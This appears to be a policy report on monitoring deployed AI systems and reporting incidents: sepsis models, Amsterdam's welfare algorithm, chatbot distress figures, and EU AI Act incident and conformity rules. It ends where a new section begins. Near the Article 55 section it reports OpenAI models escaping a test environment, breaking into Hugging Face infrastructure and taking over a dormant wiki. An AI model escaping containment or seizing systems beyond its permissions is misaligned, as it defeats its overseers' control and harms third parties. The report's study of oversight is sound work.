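If the outcome is "hired and kept for a year", the employer needs more than a year to judge any month's decisions. A provider that updates the tool every six months will have replaced each version before that evidence is available. Interviewers' ratings are available sooner, but they are a proxy and may reflect the interviewers' prejudices.

A system can also appear less accurate as it helps prevent more of the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would fall ill without help, and the doctors' response prevents 40 of those cases. Only 20 then fall ill, so the model's precision appears to drop from 60% to 20%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the real example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. One solution is to hide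 the model's output for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy on them, but this becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the model as part of normal care.

The reverse can also happen, which is more worrying. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, it starts reserving the therapy for patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the people who would benefit, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

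The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and that with treatment 70% of the slow-tumour patients and 50% of the fast-tumour patients survive six months. The AUC is then 0.60. If the fast-tumour patients go untreated and their survival falls to 30%, the AUC rises to 0.70, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would think the model had improved.

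The paper's formal results cover a simple setting with two kinds of patients, where doctors had previously treated everyone or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions because deploying it changed nothing. Their advice to look at patient outcomes and treat accuracy as secondary seems right well beyond that setting.

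An employer can't tell how many strong candidates its hiring tool rejects unless it interviews some rejected applicants at random, and these samples are small. Suppose the tool rejects 900 people a year and the employer interviews 45 of them, of whom 9 (20%) turn out to be strong candidates. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the tool may have rejected between 75 and 285 strong candidates that year. If half of the 45 are women, the margin for each sex is about 17 points, and the employer would need several years of interviews to compare them.

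### How many alerts are false?

Suppose an employer checks a selection tool every month by comparing the selection rates of 20 groups with the overall rate, and investigates any difference that is significant at the 5% level. Even if the tool treats everyone alike, about 12 of the year's 240 tests will raise an alert. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may well ignore the next alert.

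The employer could wait until a group triggers two alerts in a row, which would cut the false alarms to fewer than one a year but delay the detection of real gaps. If a real gap is large enough to trigger an alert in half of all months, one alert takes two months on average and two in a row take six. A cumulative chart, which adds up small gaps from month to month, is often better at finding slow problems. How much evidence to require also depends on the harm. A hospital should probably investigate weak evidence that a tool misses cancers in one group, while a shop can wait for strong evidence before investigating its discount emails.

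### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders had properly tested it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. The model caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in time, the patients for whom a warning could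 have made the most difference.

The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to the label. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But a hospital buys a warning system to learn what its doctors haven't noticed, so the Michigan definition fits the purpose much better. The model has also done poorly elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation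 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. They set the alert level at each site to catch 60% of cases:

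| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could get far too many alerts or far too few. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A check by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in accuracy beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis.

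The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier ones, which suggests the effect was small.

A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the model's scores, avoids the problem. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 this way on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They found no drift in weekly checks over less than six months. But depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, the same patients and scores yielded from 2,366 to 5,832 cases and an AUC from 0.85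 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through the year could easily mistake the resulting change for drift.

Practice changed slowly despite good evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam set out to build a fair model for screening welfare applications. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to pick out applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so being wrongly flagged was a burden. The city left sex, nationality and age out of the model, and judged fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged.

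Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project, based on the city's code and on tests the city ran for the journalists. The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, and that gap almost disappeared. In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications, nearly 1,600 of them according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

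| Who or what chose the applications | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, earlier applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live applications | Women, Dutch nationals |

In live use, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people for investigation than before and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city ended the pilot that November.

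Lighthouse Reports can partly explain the excess investigations. More than half of the training cases were people whom caseworkers had judged worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many applicants needed investigating, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. This imbalance doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody seems to have found out why. The 2023 applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

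Some of the difference may also be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 16.5% of 800 women and 13.5% of 800 men, the gap would not be statistically significant, but at 27.5% and 22.5% it would be. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. More data would have helped show how much of the gap was chance, but the city would have had to keep investigating people flagged by a model it suspected of bias.

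The accounts of the pilot disagree on two points. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, told the council that he would have struggled to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

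Monitoring worked in one respect, since the city found the problem within months and stopped using the system. But it then went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Before switching a system off, an organisation should know how its replacement treats the same people, and Amsterdam was unusual in having measured this. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, argued more basically that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate even if its mistakes were evenly spread.

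### Watching chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies have a vast record of conversations but usually no record of what users did next. They use four main methods to look for harm.

The first tool is a usage classifier, a model that sorts conversations or messages into categories such as "signs of self-harm". It can run during a conversation, so that the chatbot offers a crisis line or passes the user to a safer model. It can also run afterwards, to count how often each category comes up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concludes that monitoring can catch some undesired behaviour by AI models but has substantial limitations.

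Classifiers find only the problems their designers thought of. To find others, a company can have a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and group similar summaries together. Analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size, which protects privacy but also hides rare harms. Anthropic described such a system, called Clio, in 2024.

User reports are easy to collect and can reveal unexpected problems. But someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to complain, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints and serious incidents alone are enough to monitor health uses. Users also change how they ask questions as they gain experience, so pre-release tests go out of date.

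Surveys and trials can show how people fare. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, included a four-week randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people. Trials are valuable because it is hard to tell from usage data whether chatbots cause loneliness, since lonely people may use them more. This trial assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but let them choose how much to chat, so it can't fully settle whether heavy use does harm.

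### How many users are in distress?

The latest estimates from OpenAI appear to be those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

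The categories overlap. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two user figures at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same rates, those figures would be at least 700,000 and 1.5 million, but the rates may well have changed.

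To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to signs of distress, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for the signs in real conversations. It warns that small changes in method can greatly alter the results because the signs are so rare. If 1,000 in every million users are in crisis, and a classifier catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 1,900 people. That is nearly twice the true number, and fewer than half of the flags are right. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, it would flag about 2,900. The company could correct for this by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimates might be.

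The estimates also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. This comes closer to measuring harm, but OpenAI set the standards and did the measuring itself. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

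### Is the monitoring itself surveillance?

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, described her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case is a strong argument for monitoring, because the conversations contained a warning that nobody close to her had. But people may confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else will see what they write.

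Monitoring conversations for harm reduces users' privacy. A flag for possible psychosis is in effect a health record that the user did not ask for and that may be wrong. Someone could leak it, or a court could demand it. Human reviewers also read some conversations. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a former reviewer compared the work to reading people's diaries, and the article describes a tiny team that could not keep up. Users in that situation lose some privacy without gaining much protection.

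How much monitoring is justified depends on whether the aim is to count cases of harm or to intervene in them. To estimate a rate of 0.15% to within a tenth of its value, a company needs a random sample of only about 256,000 users, or 0.03% of a billion, and it can remove their names first. The objection to surveillance is fairly weak when applied to such a study, as long as the company deletes the conversations afterwards.

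To intervene, the company has to scan everyone's conversations, and to alert another person it also has to know who the user is. Offering a crisis line within the chat does little harm if the classifier is wrong, but contacting a parent or the police can do serious damage, so it needs much better evidence. The alerts also have to work, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October 2026 that ChatGPT's had not.

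Heavy monitoring may also drive users away. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's oversight. Users who most want privacy could therefore move to chatbots with no safeguards.

Asking for consent in advance avoids much of the conflict. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact. This seems a good compromise for people who set it up, though those who confide only in a chatbot may be the least likely to name anyone.

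## How are harms reported, counted and acted on?

An employer that notices its interview tool rejecting too many women usually can't repair it. The provider could, but may not know about the problem, because only the employer sees what happens to applicants. Applicants may not know that software was involved. Even for those who do, the European Commission's *AI Act* page points out that it is hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly, because many AI decisions can't be explained.

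### Joining up what each party knows

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Under the 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or component must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model could use this to demand notice before the model changes. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider has clearly prohibited that change. Many suppliers will probably prohibit it, since the clause is easy to add to a licence.

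The Act has no similar rule for the contract between provider and employer, although the harm first shows up at the employer. The provider therefore has to negotiate for the employer's data, which can reveal a gap much sooner when combined with data from other employers. In the earlier example, one employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a year needed two years to confirm a ten-point gap in selection rates. A provider with figures from 50 such employers would have about 417 applicants of each sex every month, and the gap would normally be statistically significant within the first month. Employers would only have to send counts of applicants and interviews by sex. Some will still refuse because the figures could be used against them in court, so the contract should say who may see the figures.

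Someone then has to be responsible for reading the figures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models divides this work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At a company that sells hiring tools, a board committee might oversee the risk and the head of the product own it, while a separate team runs the monitoring and auditors check that the arrangement works. The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A firm of ten people can't fill all four roles separately, but it can have alarms handled by someone who wouldn't lose sales by acting on them.

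Complaints can reveal faults that don't show up in the figures, such as an application form that doesn't work with a blind applicant's screen reader. They are most useful if the employer passes them on to the provider with the date and the version of the tool, because the provider may have received the same complaint from other customers. People can also complain to the authorities under Article 85 of the Act.

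An escalation rule specifies who must do what, and how quickly. For example, a recruiter might have to report a suspected fault the same day, and a manager might have a week to check the selection rates. If the gap between groups is above a level agreed in advance, the manager suspends the tool and calls the provider. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a deployer should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours of identifying it. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. An employer with no access to the model would struggle to investigate its faults, so it has good reason to get a working emergency contact before it signs the contract.

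The power to suspend a system is useful only if the person who holds it can act without waiting for the next management meeting, and if the employer has another way to shortlist applicants in the meantime. Repairing a system needs more care, because Article 73 requires the provider to tell the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of the incident. The draft guidance lists overwriting the training data, changing the logs and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such changes. The safest order is to switch the system off, copy everything and notify the authority before fixing the fault.

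### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where the incident happened. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which is close to the OECD's, covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

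The word "indirectly" matters because most of these systems advise people instead of acting alone. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the harm to the patient still counts. But the draft guidance would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The table shows the deadlines, counted from when the provider (or, in some cases, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. It also includes the deadlines that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives from the code for the most capable general-purpose models.

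| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable general-purpose models (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

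A provider that doesn't yet know enough for a complete report can send an incomplete one first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. The authority must also pass reports about fundamental rights to the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

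Under the amendment, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it must usually report instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the company's home country, which may not be where the harm occurred.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission's page still offered only the draft in May 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. The postponement of the high-risk rules has made it less urgent. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry widely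 criticised the terms in the definition as vague, and the draft clarifies them unevenly. It suggests that property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious, but it leaves the example for medical devices blank.

### Why discrimination is hard to report case by case

The definition requires harm to health or property to be serious, but it doesn't use that word for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Taken literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection a serious incident. The draft guidance instead limits reports to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", since authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That concern is reasonable, and the draft still requires reports of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. Recognising that a system has excluded people this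 way is the harder problem.

Suppose a tool unlawfully favours men, and selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women for interview. At the men's rate, ten more women would have been interviewed, but nobody can say which ten of the 80 who were rejected. Each has a one-in-eight chance of having lost an interview because of the bias. Under the draft guidance, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. None of the 80 women's cases meets that test individually, although ten of the women lost an interview because of the bias.

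Treating the whole pattern as one incident solves this problem but creates another, because the reporting deadline runs from when the provider "becomes aware" of the incident. Unlike a death, a gap in selection rates has no single date. It might be six points in January, nine in February and seven in March, and the provider could describe it as preliminary for a long time. A provider that never compares selection rates for men and women may never become aware of a gap. It would probably be breaking its monitoring duty under Article 72, but it would have no incident to report.

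The shortest deadline, which applies to a "widespread infringement", can make this worse. The term includes a company engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three EU countries at once, so a biased hiring tool on sale in Poland, Germany and Spain could qualify. Its provider would then have two days to report a harm that may have taken months to establish. The provider could send an incomplete report, but the deadline gives it another reason to delay concluding that the tool has caused harm.

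Regular reporting would suit this kind of harm better. Providers could send the authority the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group every quarter, whether or not anything looked wrong. EU medical device law already has a similar rule, which requires manufacturers to report significant increases in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious enough to report individually. Regular reporting would add costs, and figures from small samples would be noisy. Pooling employers' figures at the provider would reduce both problems, but it could hide discrimination at a single employer.

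### The separate duty for the most capable models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no specific deadlines, so those in the table come from the voluntary code. Developers that follow the code also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The final report has to describe the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. These developers must keep the records for at least five years.

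The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. OpenAI has used the channel at least twice. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

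The second report concerned a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the event doesn't obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission confirmed the report but did not say when it arrived or which provision it came under, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was prompt. By November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

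These cases suggest that large developers will report a spectacular event that is likely to become public anyway. They provide little evidence about less visible harms. For example, if a user takes her own life after a chatbot encouraged her to, the developer may see only that she stopped sending messages.

Few other places require any reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only China and the EU as requiring them for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since passed a law, and New York's will apply from 2027. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes both laws as covering only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires companies to publish the reports.

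### What 480 public incidents can show

Researchers therefore rely mostly on databases built from news stories. The two main ones are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha and colleagues warn that both record only a fraction of harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. For example, neither is likely to include a biased credit model that has been refusing loans unnoticed for three years.

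Counting the entries accurately is also hard. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm in the US, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to check whether anyone had been monitoring the systems that failed. They kept 480 of 1,365 records, all from 2020 to 2026, after excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports for signs of the practices that the EU AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's voluntary framework call for. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article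 72 of the EU AI Act. The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the rest.

Internally detected incidents met Article 72 at least partly in 87.5% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the others. Mumtaz and colleagues say this 17-fold difference suggests that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single measure an organisation can take.

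That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. The software scored compliance with Article 72 partly on how the incident was detected and partly on words about monitoring in the text, so incidents that companies found themselves started with an advantage in the comparison. The significance test can't correct for this, because it only rules out chance. On the NIST framework, whose score also covers how the organisation responded, among other things, internally detected incidents scored only 1.65 times as high. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the smaller ratio is consistent with the scoring method having produced much of the larger one.

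The 77.1% figure doesn't measure law-breaking, because Article 72 applied to none of these systems for most of the period. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest also may not mention the police force's monitoring logs, even if they exist. Mumtaz and colleagues have not checked the software's coding against experts' judgement, which they list as future work.

The 5% figure partly reflects the study's reliance on news stories, which leave out faults that companies fix before anyone else notices, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. The study does show that when an AI failure becomes public, outsiders have nearly always found it, so an authority that relied on companies' own reports would miss many of the cases that reach the news. Mumtaz and colleagues also found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside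 pressure.

### Counting uses as well as harms

Suppose reports about a chatbot double from 100 to 200 in a year, while its uses rise from 10 million to 40 million. Reports per million uses fall from 10 to 5, so the chatbot seems to have become safer even though more people have been harmed. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that people report

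If reported harms per million uses halve from one year to the next, the actual rate has halved only if people reported the same share of harms in both years. If that share also halved, perhaps because newspapers covered them less, each use is as dangerous as before.

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method to address this problem. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period, and then estimates the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. If both are rising, the harm is "escalating", and if both are falling, it is "receding". If exposure rises but each exposure becomes less harmful, it is "mitigating". If exposure falls but each exposure becomes more harmful, it is "concentrating". If the data are too poor, the analyst should decline to answer, as the researchers did for cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

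Their main example is chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, and the method classes the problem as mitigating, with a probability of 59%. But the number of bad conversations rose by 1.6 million, so the label is misleading without the totals.

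The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's data. Mengesha and colleagues took the company's October 2025 figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning and applied it to both years and to every chatbot. The evidence that responses improved also comes from OpenAI, which rated its own models in conversations chosen to be difficult. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore largely extends OpenAI's account of ChatGPT to its competitors, and companion apps popular with teenagers could have become more dangerous without changing the result. Mengesha and colleagues are open about these assumptions, and better figures were not available. Regulators could improve such estimates considerably by requiring companies to publish how often people use their systems and for what.

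Complaint rates are easier to calculate for hiring tools, because the provider can count every applicant the tool scores. Twelve complaints among 2,000 applicants is a rate 1,000 times higher than twelve among two million.

### What medical devices add

Medical device makers have had to report injuries for decades. In the United States, manufacturers must generally report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred, which covers many near misses. Article 73 has no equivalent requirement. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, so the regulator doesn't depend entirely on the manufacturer.

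EU device law also defines an incident more broadly than the draft AI guidance would. Its definition covers user errors caused by a device's ergonomic design, and harm from inadequate information supplied by the manufacturer. It would include a nurse misreading a risk score because of a confusing display. Under the draft AI guidance, a recruiter's similar mistake with a hiring tool might not count if the provider could call the mistake unexpected.

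Even this older system works poorly for AI. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues published a study of US reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, and the researchers concluded that the system was not enough to judge whether AI devices are safe and effective. A device with no reports may be safe, or hardly anyone may use it, or its users may not notice its mistakes. The FDA warns against calculating rates of harm from its database, because reporting is incomplete and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

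Reporting works much better for a broken pump than for a model that is wrong too often, as the sepsis model described earlier shows. When it failed to raise an alert, the doctor saw a patient getting worse and had no sign that the software had failed. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases only by going through thousands of hospital stays, and no single case would have revealed the failure rate.

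The EU's rules may also split the evidence about medical AI. Under Article 73, providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law already requires them to report deaths and injuries. If a sepsis model missed more cases among Black patients, the provider would report the deaths under device law and the discrimination under the AI Act. Each country chooses which authority receives the AI Act reports, and it would make sense to choose the one that already receives the device reports.

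## How is compliance with the mandatory duties checked?

Regulators mostly check compliance by reading companies' own documents. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool will usually assess its own system before sale, and an authority may look at it later. New York City instead requires an outside audit with public results, but it sets no standard the results must meet. Its law, in force since July 2023, is the first broad test of compulsory bias audits, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

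### The EU route

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment starts with technical documentation. For the interview tool, the provider would have to document where the 50,000 old applications came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, how accurate the tool is for the groups it will be used on, and how the provider will monitor it after sale.

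For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to look at the data or repeat a test. The provider checks that its quality-management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's requirements. It compares the tool's documentation with the rules for high-risk systems and confirms that it built the tool and set up monitoring as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

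Some systems need an outside check by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Biometric systems such as face recognition need this check unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedures in their own laws, which often require a check by a notified body.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) calls the Act's duties "predominantly self-regulatory". It contrasts them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with more than 45 million users to have an independent audit every year.

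Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and there are practical reasons for it: few organisations are qualified to assess AI, an outside review would add months to each release, and the provider knows its own system best. Self-assessment works tolerably well for toys because an inspector can buy one and check whether the small parts come off. But an inspector would need thousands of realistic applications to learn much about bias in the interview tool.

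Once a system is on sale, market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and get access to the training, validation and test data. They can ask for the source code if nothing else is enough to determine whether the system complies. They can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system, and a company that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority needs some reason to investigate one hiring tool out of hundreds. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, and researchers can't search the full technical documentation for problems because it isn't public.

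### Where the European standards stand

Harmonised standards are supposed to define what counts as a pass for providers that assess themselves, because phrases like "sufficiently representative" don't. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that it requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply only once the standard has been cited there.

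Three standards matter most here. The bias standard, prEN 18283 ("pr" marks a draft), came out in draft in November 2026, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. The dataset quality standard, prEN 18284, also still seems to be a draft. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is further along, having gone out for public comment in October 2025. None of the three appears to have been cited in the Official Journal yet.

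The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are behind schedule. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission also said it would check each requested standard before public comment, which should reduce the risk of rejecting a finished document.

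The bias standard will almost certainly miss the 2026 target because the drafters still have to address comments and the Commission has to approve and cite the final text. The citation could come before the duties for listed uses start in December 2027, but providers would have little time to change their data or tests. In the meantime, they can use an existing technical specification on treating unwanted bias, which *Standardised bias?* lists among the documents the European committee has already approved. It covers classification and regression, so it is more suitable for a tool that scores applicants than for a chatbot.

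### Should standards bodies decide how much bias is acceptable?

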